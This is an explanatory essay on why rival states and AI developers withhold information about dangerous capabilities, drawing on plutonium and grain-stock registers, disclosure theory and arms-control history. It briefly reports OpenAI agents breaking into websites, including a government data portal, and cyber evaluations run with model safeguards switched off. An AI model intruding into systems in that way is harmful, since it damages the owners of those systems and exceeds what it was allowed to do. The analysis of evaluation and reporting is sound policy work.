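# Information sharing among rival states and AI developers about dangerous capabilities, and its limits

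## What is shared, with whom, and how can it be withheld?

States and companies that face a common danger sometimes agree to tell one another what they hold or have found. Governments report grain stocks so that others can foresee shortages, nuclear states report their plutonium holdings, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies warn each other about weaknesses in their models. In most such arrangements, each participant supplies its own figures. The participants are also rivals, and the facts that best show the size of the danger are often the ones a rival would most like to know.

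Reporting on civilian plutonium shows how a state can withhold information by not filing reports. Nine states, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, are expected to report their holdings each year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which circulates the figures. *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts the total at about 379 tonnes for the end of 2024. China's last report gave 40.9 kg for the end of 2016, and by March 2026 it had sent nothing for any later year. Counting China at 40.9 kg or at zero makes no visible difference to the total, but the reports don't show how much it holds now. China may hold little more than it did in 2016 or a great deal more, and it decides whether to say so.

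A declaration is a participant's own statement of what it holds or has found. China's last declaration is a diplomatic note of September 2017, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). A register is a standing list of declarations in a common format, kept by a named body. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* is a register with entries going back to a Japanese letter of December 1997. The pool is the combined data that participants contribute, here the 379 tonnes and the underlying national figures. Withholding means failing to contribute relevant information, whatever the motive. Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declarer does not control.

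### Stocks, test results, vulnerabilities and incidents

Stocks are the easiest thing to declare because they are measured in units, such as tonnes, that anyone can add up across countries. They are harder to check from outside, though the plutonium register gives some help where one state stores another's material. For example, Japan reports holding 14.079 tonnes of its plutonium in France, which is consistent with the 14.45 tonnes of foreign plutonium that France declares on its soil. Where a state declares nothing, outsiders have to estimate the figure. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates China's military plutonium, which is separate from its civilian stock, at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. That margin of error is about fifteen times China's last civilian declaration. Grain analysts sometimes don't attempt an estimate and leave China's very large stocks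 out of the world balance, as the Reuters columnist Karen Braun notes.

For AI, the corresponding stock is computing power. An actor's compute holdings are the AI chips and data centres it owns or can use. A large AI computing cluster is a site where many thousands of specialised chips train or run AI models, and outsiders usually describe its size by the electricity its equipment can draw. A public ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the biggest operating site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

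The New Carlisle figure is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, and often estimate the power of the chips from the cooling equipment they can see. They think such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which gives New Carlisle a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. A building is hard to hide, but its exact contents and the identity of its user are easier to keep private. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as the user, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that rental arrangements at particular sites are often secret. The definition therefore has to cover chips that an actor "can use" as well as those it owns. Rented chips could still be counted twice in the pool if owner and tenant both declare them, or missed if each leaves them to the other.

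A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions. The evaluations that matter here look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack. For an exercise named Zero Energy, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated computer network for a fictional company and set AI models to break in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results are specific to the test conditions, in which the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no human defenders were on the network.

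Evaluators can score such a result, but the scores can't be added together as tonnes can. Earlier in 2026, the same institute found that another model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles. That 73% can't be added to a pass on Zero Energy, and even comparing two models requires that both were given the same test under the same conditions.

An outsider needs access to a model to check a test result. Some developers release a model's weights, the files that make it up, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several such exercises. One found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. When a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest current capability)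 keeps its weights private, an outsider needs its cooperation, especially to test a version without safeguards.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. A count of vulnerabilities is not very informative, since one serious flaw can outweigh a hundred trivial ones. The recipient of a report can often check it easily by trying the trick on its own model. A competitor mainly gains a chance to repair its own product, but a criminal gains a working attack. Vulnerabilities therefore carry an information hazard, the harm that comes when true information reaches someone who can misuse it or react badly to it.

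Competition law already treats some of these kinds of information differently. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities issued a statement that gave companies some reassurance about exchanging technical signs of cyberattack, as distinct from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the statement is a useful model for AI companies that share threats and vulnerabilities, but that it does not necessarily settle whether they can coordinate on capabilities or release dates. A jailbreak is therefore fairly safe to share with a competitor, but sharing an unreleased model's test scores is much more doubtful, because they may reveal how far ahead the company is and what it will sell next.

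An incident is something that has already gone wrong, as when OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Participants can count incidents once they agree on what qualifies. The company at fault does not fully control the information, because there is often a victim who may find out and speak up independently. Rivals mostly learn what to avoid from an incident. Reporting one is embarrassing and may expose the reporter to legal liability.

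### Three directions of flow

Information can pass between competitors, from a firm to a government, or between governments. The main example of exchange between AI competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information. Firms also give the AI Security Institute, a government body, access to some models before launch. The institute tests these models itself, which gives officials more reliable evidence than the company's own claims.

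Governments share information most readily with allies. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Rivals share less. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, ahead of the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models. Testing methods are much less sensitive than results. Two governments could agree on how to run a cyber evaluation without either learning what the other's best model scored.

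The risk of sharing a fact depends on who receives it. A company might show an unreleased model's scores to a government laboratory but not to a competitor. It also has to consider that the government may publish the scores, pass them to an ally or use them as grounds for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will limit what they tell one another if joining a sharing forum exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. This effect is plausible, though the Forum has an interest in claiming it because it represents companies that such duties would bind.

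### Ongoing sharing and incident reporting

The same paper distinguishes ongoing sharing from incident reporting, two activities that people often confuse. In ongoing sharing, parties exchange findings, lessons and information about threats with each other, usually voluntarily and before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting begins when an event meets set criteria. The report goes one way, normally from a company to an authority, within a fixed time and usually under a legal duty. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum told a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

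Under a reporting duty with a clear trigger and a deadline, silence is a breach, at least once somebody discovers the event. Ongoing sharing has no set trigger or deadline, so a company that found something worrying in March and mentioned it in September, or never, may have broken no rule. Near misses may be the most useful warnings, but they tend to be left to ongoing sharing because they do not meet the threshold for a formal report. The plutonium register is also a continuing exchange, but its annual schedule lets everyone see which years are missing.

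A vague trigger for reporting gives governments back much of their freedom to withhold information. Before the November talks between the United States and China, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether their agreement defined an "incident", and whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Without a definition, either government could decide that nothing reportable had happened.

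### A scale of withholding

Withholding comes in degrees. From the most open refusal to the best hidden, they run as follows.

1. Not joining. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies, among them Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" and so agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

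2. Joining but not reporting. China's plutonium entries stop at 2016, though its last note still referred to its commitment under the reporting guidelines. Nuclear warheads supply another case. Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023, and the last totals from the treaty's data exchange are for September 2022. The United States published its own totals once more, in May 2023, and had released none since when the United Nations (2025) circulated a working paper on the subject.

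3. Reporting late or in coarse totals. The United States had not sent its plutonium figures for 2023 by March 2025, so the compilers of the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) reused those for 2022. Belgium, for its part, declares "not zero, but less than 50 kg" in some categories.

4. Reporting selectively. Germany declares no separated plutonium on its territory and leaves out what it owns abroad, which the Panel believes to be under a tonne. Everything in such a declaration can be true. An AI developer could do the same by publishing the dangerous-capability tests that its model failed and leaving out the ones it passed.

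5. Reporting falsely. A false figure fills the space where a gap would otherwise show, and only verification can expose it. International inspectors from the IAEA or Euratom, the European nuclear agency, safeguard about 146 of the 379 declared tonnes of plutonium. For the other 232 or so, readers depend much more on the declaring governments.

The order reflects how hard each kind of withholding is to notice, and is a poor guide to blame or damage. The missing American report may have been an administrative lapse, and the Panel thought the numbers had probably not changed. Belgium's vague figure of "less than 50 kg" cannot affect a world total much, even though it leaves room for more plutonium than China's entire last declaration. A participant that has a large stock and reports nothing can do more harm to the pooled information than one that has a small stock and lies about it.

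The scale does not cover a participant that does not know its own figure. Someone who owns a plutonium store can weigh the plutonium, at least roughly, but an AI developer has no comparable figure until somebody runs a test, and the test may understate what the model can do. The Zero Energy exercise took five months to design, build and secure, and was beaten on its first use. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

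Test results also depend on how much money and computing power the testers use. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an earlier exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit, and the testers expected a larger budget to bring better results. Anthropic could therefore have reported "3 out of 10" in good faith and still have given the pool a figure that was too low.

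A developer can also benefit from not running an expensive test, because it then has no result to withhold. Outsiders see the same empty entry whether a developer skipped the test or ran it and kept the result secret.

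## Why would a participant withhold what everyone gains from pooling?

Readers of a register can learn something from an empty entry, because they can ask why the participant left it empty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used this idea to argue that withholding should usually fail. He imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

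Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) presents a similar model of a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer, and suggests that it also fits a regulated firm facing its regulator. In the model, the salesman discloses everything that matters because the customer treats any omission with "extreme skepticism".

### Five developers and a regulator

Suppose five AI developers have models with danger levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A regulator knows that all five levels exist but not which developer has which. It can check any level a developer reports, and it assumes that a silent developer's level is the average of those still silent. Each developer wants to look as safe as possible.

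If nobody reports, the regulator assumes every developer is at the average, 3. This makes developers 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they report. The average of the silent developers rises to 4, so developer 3 reports too. The remaining two average 4.5, so developer 4 reports. Developer 5 can stay silent, but the regulator now knows it is at 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

This works only if reports are easy to make and check, the regulator knows that each developer knows its own score, and the regulator acts on silence. Milgrom points out that his game has another equilibrium, in which the customer ignores the salesman and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. He sets it aside because a customer would be foolish to ignore good information. Public bodies often treat silence less strictly than his customer does, though. The compilers who reused old figures for the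 missing American plutonium report made a sensible guess, but a state that expects such treatment has little reason to report promptly.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as bad news. A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but attract an investor, so a developer that stays silent might be hiding a high score from the regulator or a low score from the investor.

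Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he has seen. A regulator with time to study three of a developer's twenty evaluations should expect to receive the three most reassuring. It can avoid being misled by assuming that the other seventeen are no more reassuring than these, but it still doesn't learn their results.

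### When reporting has a cost

Reporting may harm a developer for reasons unrelated to the regulator's opinion of it. A competitor could read the score, work out which methods are succeeding and catch up sooner. The standard model of costly disclosure is Verrecchia's, from 1983. As Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, a manager in this model releases news about an asset's value only if the news is good enough to pass a threshold. The threshold exists because disclosure is costly.

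Suppose filing a report is as bad for a developer as 1.2 extra points of danger. With everyone silent, the regulator's estimate again starts at 3. Developer 1 reports, because 1 plus 1.2 is 2.2, which is better than 3. The remaining four average 3.5, so developer 2 also reports, at 3.2. Developers 3, 4 and 5 now average 4. Developer 3 stays silent, because reporting would put it at 4.2. Developers 4 and 5 have even less reason to report, so the unravelling stops with three of the five developers silent.

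The outcome depends on what the regulator expects. If it had assumed that only developers 4 and 5 would keep quiet, it would have read silence as 4.5, and developer 3 would have preferred to report at 4.2. Both outcomes are stable. A regulator with a reputation for suspicion can therefore get one more report from the same five companies, but still none from the two most dangerous.

Zhu adds that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which could help explain why companies publish some accounting figures late. If the cost in the example drops to 0.8 because competitors have caught up, developer 3 reports after all, since reporting now comes to 3.8 and staying silent to 4. A company that publishes test scores months after running the tests may have been waiting for the scores to lose their value to rivals.

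### When nobody knows who has tested

Managers also withhold facts that are useless to a competitor. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) gives the example of earnings forecasts, which can move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose. Milgrom had already suggested modelling this by treating the number of facts a salesman has as uncertain and impossible to verify.

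Suppose that reporting is free again, but each developer has a 50% chance of having run no test. A developer that has a score can prove it, while one that has no score cannot prove that it has none. Developers that tested at 4 or 5 can now hide among those that never tested. Developers 1, 2 and 3 are silent half the time and developers 4 and 5 are silent all the time, so the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is

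(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3.5 = 12 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 3.4.

A developer whose test shows level 3 still prefers to report, because the regulator would otherwise treat it as if it were at 3.4. One whose test shows level 4 or 5 prefers to hide the result. Part of the burden falls on harmless developers that have not tested, because the regulator treats even a company at level 1 as if it were at 3.4.

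Hiding results becomes harder as more developers test. If only one developer in ten had run no test, the regulator would estimate a silent developer's level at about 4.3, so a developer at level 4 would look better by reporting. A legal duty to test could bring out results that developers already have, because they could no longer explain their silence by saying they hadn't tested.

Costs and missing tests both make silence ambiguous. A regulator that knew only the original argument would rate every silent developer's danger at 5. This would overstate developer 3's danger by two points in the example with a cost of 1.2. The United States made a similar error about Iraq, with much worse consequences.

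### Monitoring that shows too much

Between hostile states, disclosure can help an enemy to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) base their theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* on this danger. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing on the settlement that a race would lead to. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by letting the other side inspect it thoroughly, so they ask why states so rarely do.

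They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspection that confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the monitoring state is tempted to exploit the information. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In the model, states A and B bargain repeatedly over a disputed prize. In each period, A either makes an offer or takes a costly action, which can represent an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects any offer, and may then invest secretly in arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. Monitoring gives no false alarms.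 But openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. Some deals need no cooperation from B, because A can see enough with its own satellites and spies. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

Here δ is the weight the states put on the next period relative to the present one, and *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict. *W* is what B would have once armed, and *V* is what it would have after being caught and punished. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A learns of the attempt, either by detecting it or because it succeeds and the weapons appear. The right-hand side is B's expected profit from one secret attempt.

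Suppose, using invented figures, that δ is 0.9, an attempt costs 10 and succeeds one time in ten, success is worth 300 more to B than punishment, and the deal saves 53. B's expected profit from an attempt is then 17. A needs just under a 30% chance of detecting a failed attempt to outweigh that profit, so monitoring can be far from perfect and still deter cheating.

If A's satellites and spies can't give it the chance of detection it needs, B has to open up. But every increase in openness may also make an attack on B more attractive, and beyond some level A would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. Suppose A needs a 30% chance of detection and B is safe as long as that chance is no higher than 50%. The two can agree on any level from 30% to 50%. If B's other secrets are so close to the inspected sites that B is safe only up to 20%, no level of monitoring will satisfy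 both.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, because B loses nothing by allowing as much monitoring as A needs. They add in their online appendix that when there is no deal, B refuses monitoring even though A already knows that B is arming. B's concealment is then "entirely about preserving advantage in conflict", not about hiding the weapons programme.

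The severity of the trade-off depends on the item to be limited and what surrounds it. Warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships, so they are much easier to monitor than cyber weapons of similar importance. Plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are few and bulky, but turning that material into a weapon is quick, and a state can disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing at many military bases. A state also risks more by showing an item when it keeps more secrets nearby.

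### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspections mainly to protect Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and in captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether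 giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts mentioned the other explanation. The officials had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. But they were reasoning like Grossman's apple buyers, when even an Iraq without weapons had a strong reason to withhold information.

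It is less certain that a deal would have followed if Saddam had felt safe. Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the American-led Iraq Survey Group did settle the matter at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country, so its success is weak evidence of what a government still in power would have accepted.

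Between the world wars, the great powers agreed in the Washington and London naval treaties to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. Inspectors had successfully monitored such limits in Germany after 1918, but Germany had lost the war and had no choice but to let them in.

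Britain refused inspections largely to hide how little it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers particularly worried about France finding out, because it was relying on a British promise of help against Germany. A state may therefore withhold a figure from a partner as well as from an enemy. By Grossman's reasoning, France should have inferred from the refusal that the stores were empty. But Britain had other military secrets to protect and might have refused inspectors even with full stores.

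The Cold War offers the best comparisons, because the same two states failed to reach an agreement and later succeeded. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I negotiations produced limits after satellites gave each side a better view of the other. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to sensitive American factories.

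A second round from 1985 to 1987 succeeded with narrower inspections. The Americans proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also reconsidered their military's objections and decided that the generals were mostly covering up waste and incompetence. The resulting INF Treaty eliminated the whole class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, so better inspection methods were not the only change, but they addressed the objection that had blocked the earlier talks.

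The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, which shows how important the settings are, but not that the trade-off caused that spending. The documents are convincing evidence that governments worried about what inspectors would learn, but weaker evidence that the worry was always sincere, as the case of the Soviet generals shows.

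### The other motives

The trade-off accounts for a participant's fear that a rival will use the information against it, but the theory is less useful for explaining several other reasons for withholding.

| Motive | How it leads to withholding | Place in Coe and Vaynman's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | A participant benefits from other people's reports and saves itself the work of making its own | Absent: the model has no common pool |
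| Bargaining advantage | A participant hides its strength or weakness to get better terms | Included: each side's prospects in a conflict determine the offers it gets |
| Legal exposure | A report gives a court or regulator grounds to act | Absent: A punishes secret arming, but no law applies to B's other conduct |
| Embarrassment at home | A report exposes failure to voters, shareholders or superiors | Absent from the model, but visible in the Soviet case |
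| Fear of leaks | The shared body lets a rival see what it has collected | Outside the formal model: Coe and Vaynman raise it when they discuss third-party monitors |

One way to separate these motives is to ask which would remain if confidentiality were perfect. Coe and Vaynman describe a third party that inspects a state and tells the other side only whether the state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but participants have to believe that the third party is impartial and that no rival has infiltrated it. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition. Suppose, then, that a shared body never leaks, never takes sides and publishes only the result its members have agreed on.

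Fear of leaks disappears by definition, and most of the fear of rivals disappears too. In the example with five developers, if the whole loss of 1.2 came from rivals reading the reports, developers 3 and 4 would now report and only developer 5 would stay silent. Some risk remains when members need the sensitive fact itself. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a later article on the trade-off, gives the example of an agreement that requires a state to reveal where its bases are. The list that proves compliance is also a list of targets, and controlling the inspectors' equipment can't change that. A developer warning others about a new method of attack has a similar problem, because it has to describe the method.

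Keeping declarations secret removes only part of the bargaining motive for withholding. A state need not worry that a rival will see its figure and make a worse offer. But if the members use the declarations to decide who must cut back or pay more, each still has a reason to declare too little. Secrecy may even make this worse, because outsiders who might have spotted a false figure never see it.

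Even perfect confidentiality prevents only some of the embarrassment that disclosure can cause. It protects a government from its newspapers and a company from its shareholders, but it does not protect people who must report figures to their superiors before anyone can declare them, such as Soviet officers reporting to the Politburo or local grain officials reporting to a ministry. These people may distort the figures before the shared body receives them.

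A developer still faces legal risk whenever the body that receives its report can also punish it. Keeping the report from competitors doesn't remove that risk. The developer would need a different kind of protection, a promise that the regulator won't use the report against it, but this has its own drawbacks because the regulator may have good reason to act. Tests would also still be missing, because the developers that tested at 4 and 5 were hiding from the regulator all along and would continue to do so.

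Confidentiality does not reduce free riding. Suppose that a developer loses 2 by writing up a test result and each of the other four gains 1. The total gain of 4 exceeds the loss, but the developer doing the work already knows its own result and gains nothing. All five may reason this way and share nothing, even if none of them has anything to hide. The body could give results only to members that contribute, but it would then have to judge whether a contribution is worth anything.

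Adding members does not reliably reduce withholding. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties that each try to influence the same decision-maker. Under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, each party reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and the decision-maker can end up worse informed after more parties join. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, each party reveals more if the others do. Although these parties are trying to persuade someone and so are not strictly free riders, the result suggests that a shared body should focus on raising the cost of concealment rather than on adding members.

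## What happened when states were asked to declare sensitive stocks?

The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) pools data on food crops but has no way to penalise concealment. The G20 group of large economies set it up in 2011, after food prices surged in 2007–2008 and again in 2010. AMIS's *Enhancing Market Transparency* (2011) argued that governments had known too little about world harvests and stocks, that some had made the surges worse with hasty policies, and that better data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans would reduce the panic. The international organisations behind the plan recommended that G20 governments commit to supplying timely and accurate figures for production, consumption and stocks, and the G20 took up the proposal.

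Each AMIS member names experts, known as focal points, who provide national figures. A secretariat of international organisations, hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), assesses the quality of the data, according to an FAO paper on the system's structure. It also publishes world totals. AMIS has no inspectors, and a member that sends nothing faces no penalty.

Stocks matter most in a food crisis, because a country without them has to buy grain after a bad harvest at whatever price it finds. They were also what the planners knew least about. *Improving Food Market Transparency and Policy Response for Food Security* (FAO, the World Bank, the WTO and six other bodies, 2011) listed only six countries that gave figures for grain left at the end of the season: the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, France and India. For most others, analysts started from the previous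 year's stock, added the harvest and imports, and subtracted exports, consumption and losses. An error in any of these figures carried into the stock estimate and then into the next year's. The planners admitted that it was "difficult to have complete confidence in world carryover figures". They expected that some governments would want to keep their stocks confidential, and hoped that regular meetings of national experts would help to overcome this.

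### Why China kept its grain stocks secret

China holds the world's largest grain reserves and has historically treated their size as a state secret. The fullest account of why is Schwoob's *The political dimension of agricultural markets information* (2015). She drew on almost 200 interviews from 2011 to 2014 with officials, scholars, company managers, farmers and foreign agencies, and on more than 20 more in Beijing specifically about market information. She found that the central government did not know how much usable grain it had, and that many people had reasons not to publish even what they knew.

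The ignorance began with how the state paid for storage. When the market price of grain fell below an official minimum, the state-owned company Sinograin and two others had to buy from farmers at the minimum price or above. The companies received subsidies according to how much they stored, and they reported their own stocks to the State Administration of Grain, so they were also paid for grain that existed only in their reports.

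In November 2011 Qiao Jianjun, who managed the reserves at Zhoukou in Henan province, fled abroad with 50 million dollars of public funds obtained by inflating purchase figures. The investigation uncovered misconduct by more than a hundred Sinograin employees. Li Changxuan, the head of the company's Henan branch, received a life sentence for taking 14 million yuan in bribes. Schwoob says that other managers had also declared inflated volumes.

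Some of her interviewees even claimed that people were burning granaries to hide how much grain was in them. Fires had become more frequent as anti-corruption investigators turned to state companies. But Sinograin had also run out of solid storage and was putting more and more maize in temporary straw stores, which would explain some of the fires without arson. The rumour is better evidence that people in the trade distrusted the official volumes than that anyone set fires deliberately.

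Even an honest count of tonnes would have left out the condition of the grain. Sinograin was supposed to replace a third of its reserves every year but often kept grain much longer. A professor at China Agricultural University told *China Daily* in 2014 that about a third of the stored grain had expired or was in poor condition.

Harvest figures had a similar weakness. Local officials reported production to superiors who used the same reports to decide whom to promote. This gave them a reason to exaggerate, but officials also told Schwoob that they understated very good harvests so that they could still report growth if the next year was bad. Outsiders couldn't mark every figure down by the same percentage, because the errors went in both directions.

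The size of such errors is clearest in pork, where farms and local governments received subsidies for each pig they reported. Official output in 2012 was about 53 million tonnes, while household surveys implied that people ate about 24 million. The surveys missed much of what people ate away from home, but adding 45% for this, the top of one study's range for meat in cities, raises the estimate only to about 35 million tonnes.

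Schwoob gives two main reasons why a better-informed government might still have kept quiet. By publishing corrected figures, Beijing would in effect have accused several ministries and their local offices of incompetence or fraud, and it would then have had to find and punish those responsible. Secrecy also helped to preserve agreement on food self-sufficiency. Since 1996 China had aimed to grow 95% of its own grain. Some researchers now wanted to import more to save land and water, but the army was among the strongest opponents of relaxing the target. Either side could have used a published stock figure to support its case, depending on what the figure showed.

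Officials also feared how markets would react, especially to a low figure. This worry is reasonable for a large importer, since sellers can charge more when they know a buyer is short. But Schwoob thought the reserves were very high. Traders put them at about 110 million tonnes of wheat, enough to feed the country for eleven months, 60 million of rice, enough for four months, and 40 million of maize, enough for two. The fear of revealing a shortage therefore fits maize much better than wheat. Grain sellers can't interpret China's silence as Grossman's apple buyers would, because China could be hiding either a glut or a shortage.

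The people best placed to correct the official figures had reasons to say little. Research centres depended on the government for money and sometimes for permission to publish. Grain traders compared supply with use, bought ships' cargo records, sent survey teams to farming areas and studied satellite images. Bad public data meant a lot of extra work for them, but it also let a well-informed company trade profitably and kept newcomers out of the market. Foreign survey teams had less access after trade disputes damaged relations with the United States in 2014.

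The secrecy came mostly from domestic embarrassment, bargaining and private profit. Little of it resembled the fear of attack in Coe and Vaynman's theory, though some Chinese officers did suspect foreign powers of using food as a weapon. The court cases and mismatched statistics are strong evidence that the figures were unreliable. The motives for secrecy are less certain, because Schwoob had to infer them from interviews and people in the government disagreed about whether to be more open.

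India also keeps large public reserves of wheat and rice and worries about feeding a very large population, yet it was already publishing end-of-season stocks when AMIS began. A government can therefore declare a food reserve even when it is politically sensitive. India's disclosure still has a gap, because grain held by farmers and traders is much harder to count than grain in public warehouses. A 2016 FAO presentation, part of a seminar on how to survey grain stocks, describes a project to develop better statistical methods in India, Nigeria and Bangladesh.

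### What AMIS members report now

AMIS has kept China involved. FAO's *Strengthening agricultural market information in Thailand and the Philippines* (2015) reports that China and India were both taking part in the AMIS exchange programme in 2015, and FAO (2016) reported an expert workshop on measuring stocks and consumption in China. Progress on stock data was slower. FERN, an American news organisation covering food and the environment, reported that Chinese officials were preparing in 2015 to discuss access to the stockpile data, and that an FAO economist hoped for progress by the end of that year. At the time China gave figures for production and use but treated stocks as a matter of national security. The economist thought China was somewhat more forthcoming about soybeans and cotton, although Schwoob lists both among the secret reserves.

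Membership has since grown to the G20 countries, Spain and eight other large exporters and importers, according to FAO's *Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS)*. China's stocks are still uncertain. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) for September gives three forecasts of world stocks, each with and without China, and the difference is the forecast for China. For wheat at the end of the 2026/27 season, this is 157 million tonnes using FAO's figures, 121 million using the US Department of Agriculture's and 133 million using the International Grains Council's. Only the FAO forecasts take account of information from AMIS focal points. The highest and lowest figures for China differ by about 37 million tonnes, nearly a fifth of the wheat that FAO expects all countries to export in a year.

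The three sources also disagree about wheat stocks in the rest of the world, which they put at 193, 155 and 142 million tonnes, so Chinese secrecy doesn't explain the whole disagreement. They use different methods for the same crops and sometimes different crop years. Their estimates of Chinese maize stocks are closer, at 157, 166 and 173 million tonnes. DeMoss and colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture's office in China forecast 168 million, with consumption exceeding the harvest and imports combined by 10 million tonnes. Several teams of analysts can reach similar figures without any of them having inspected the stocks.

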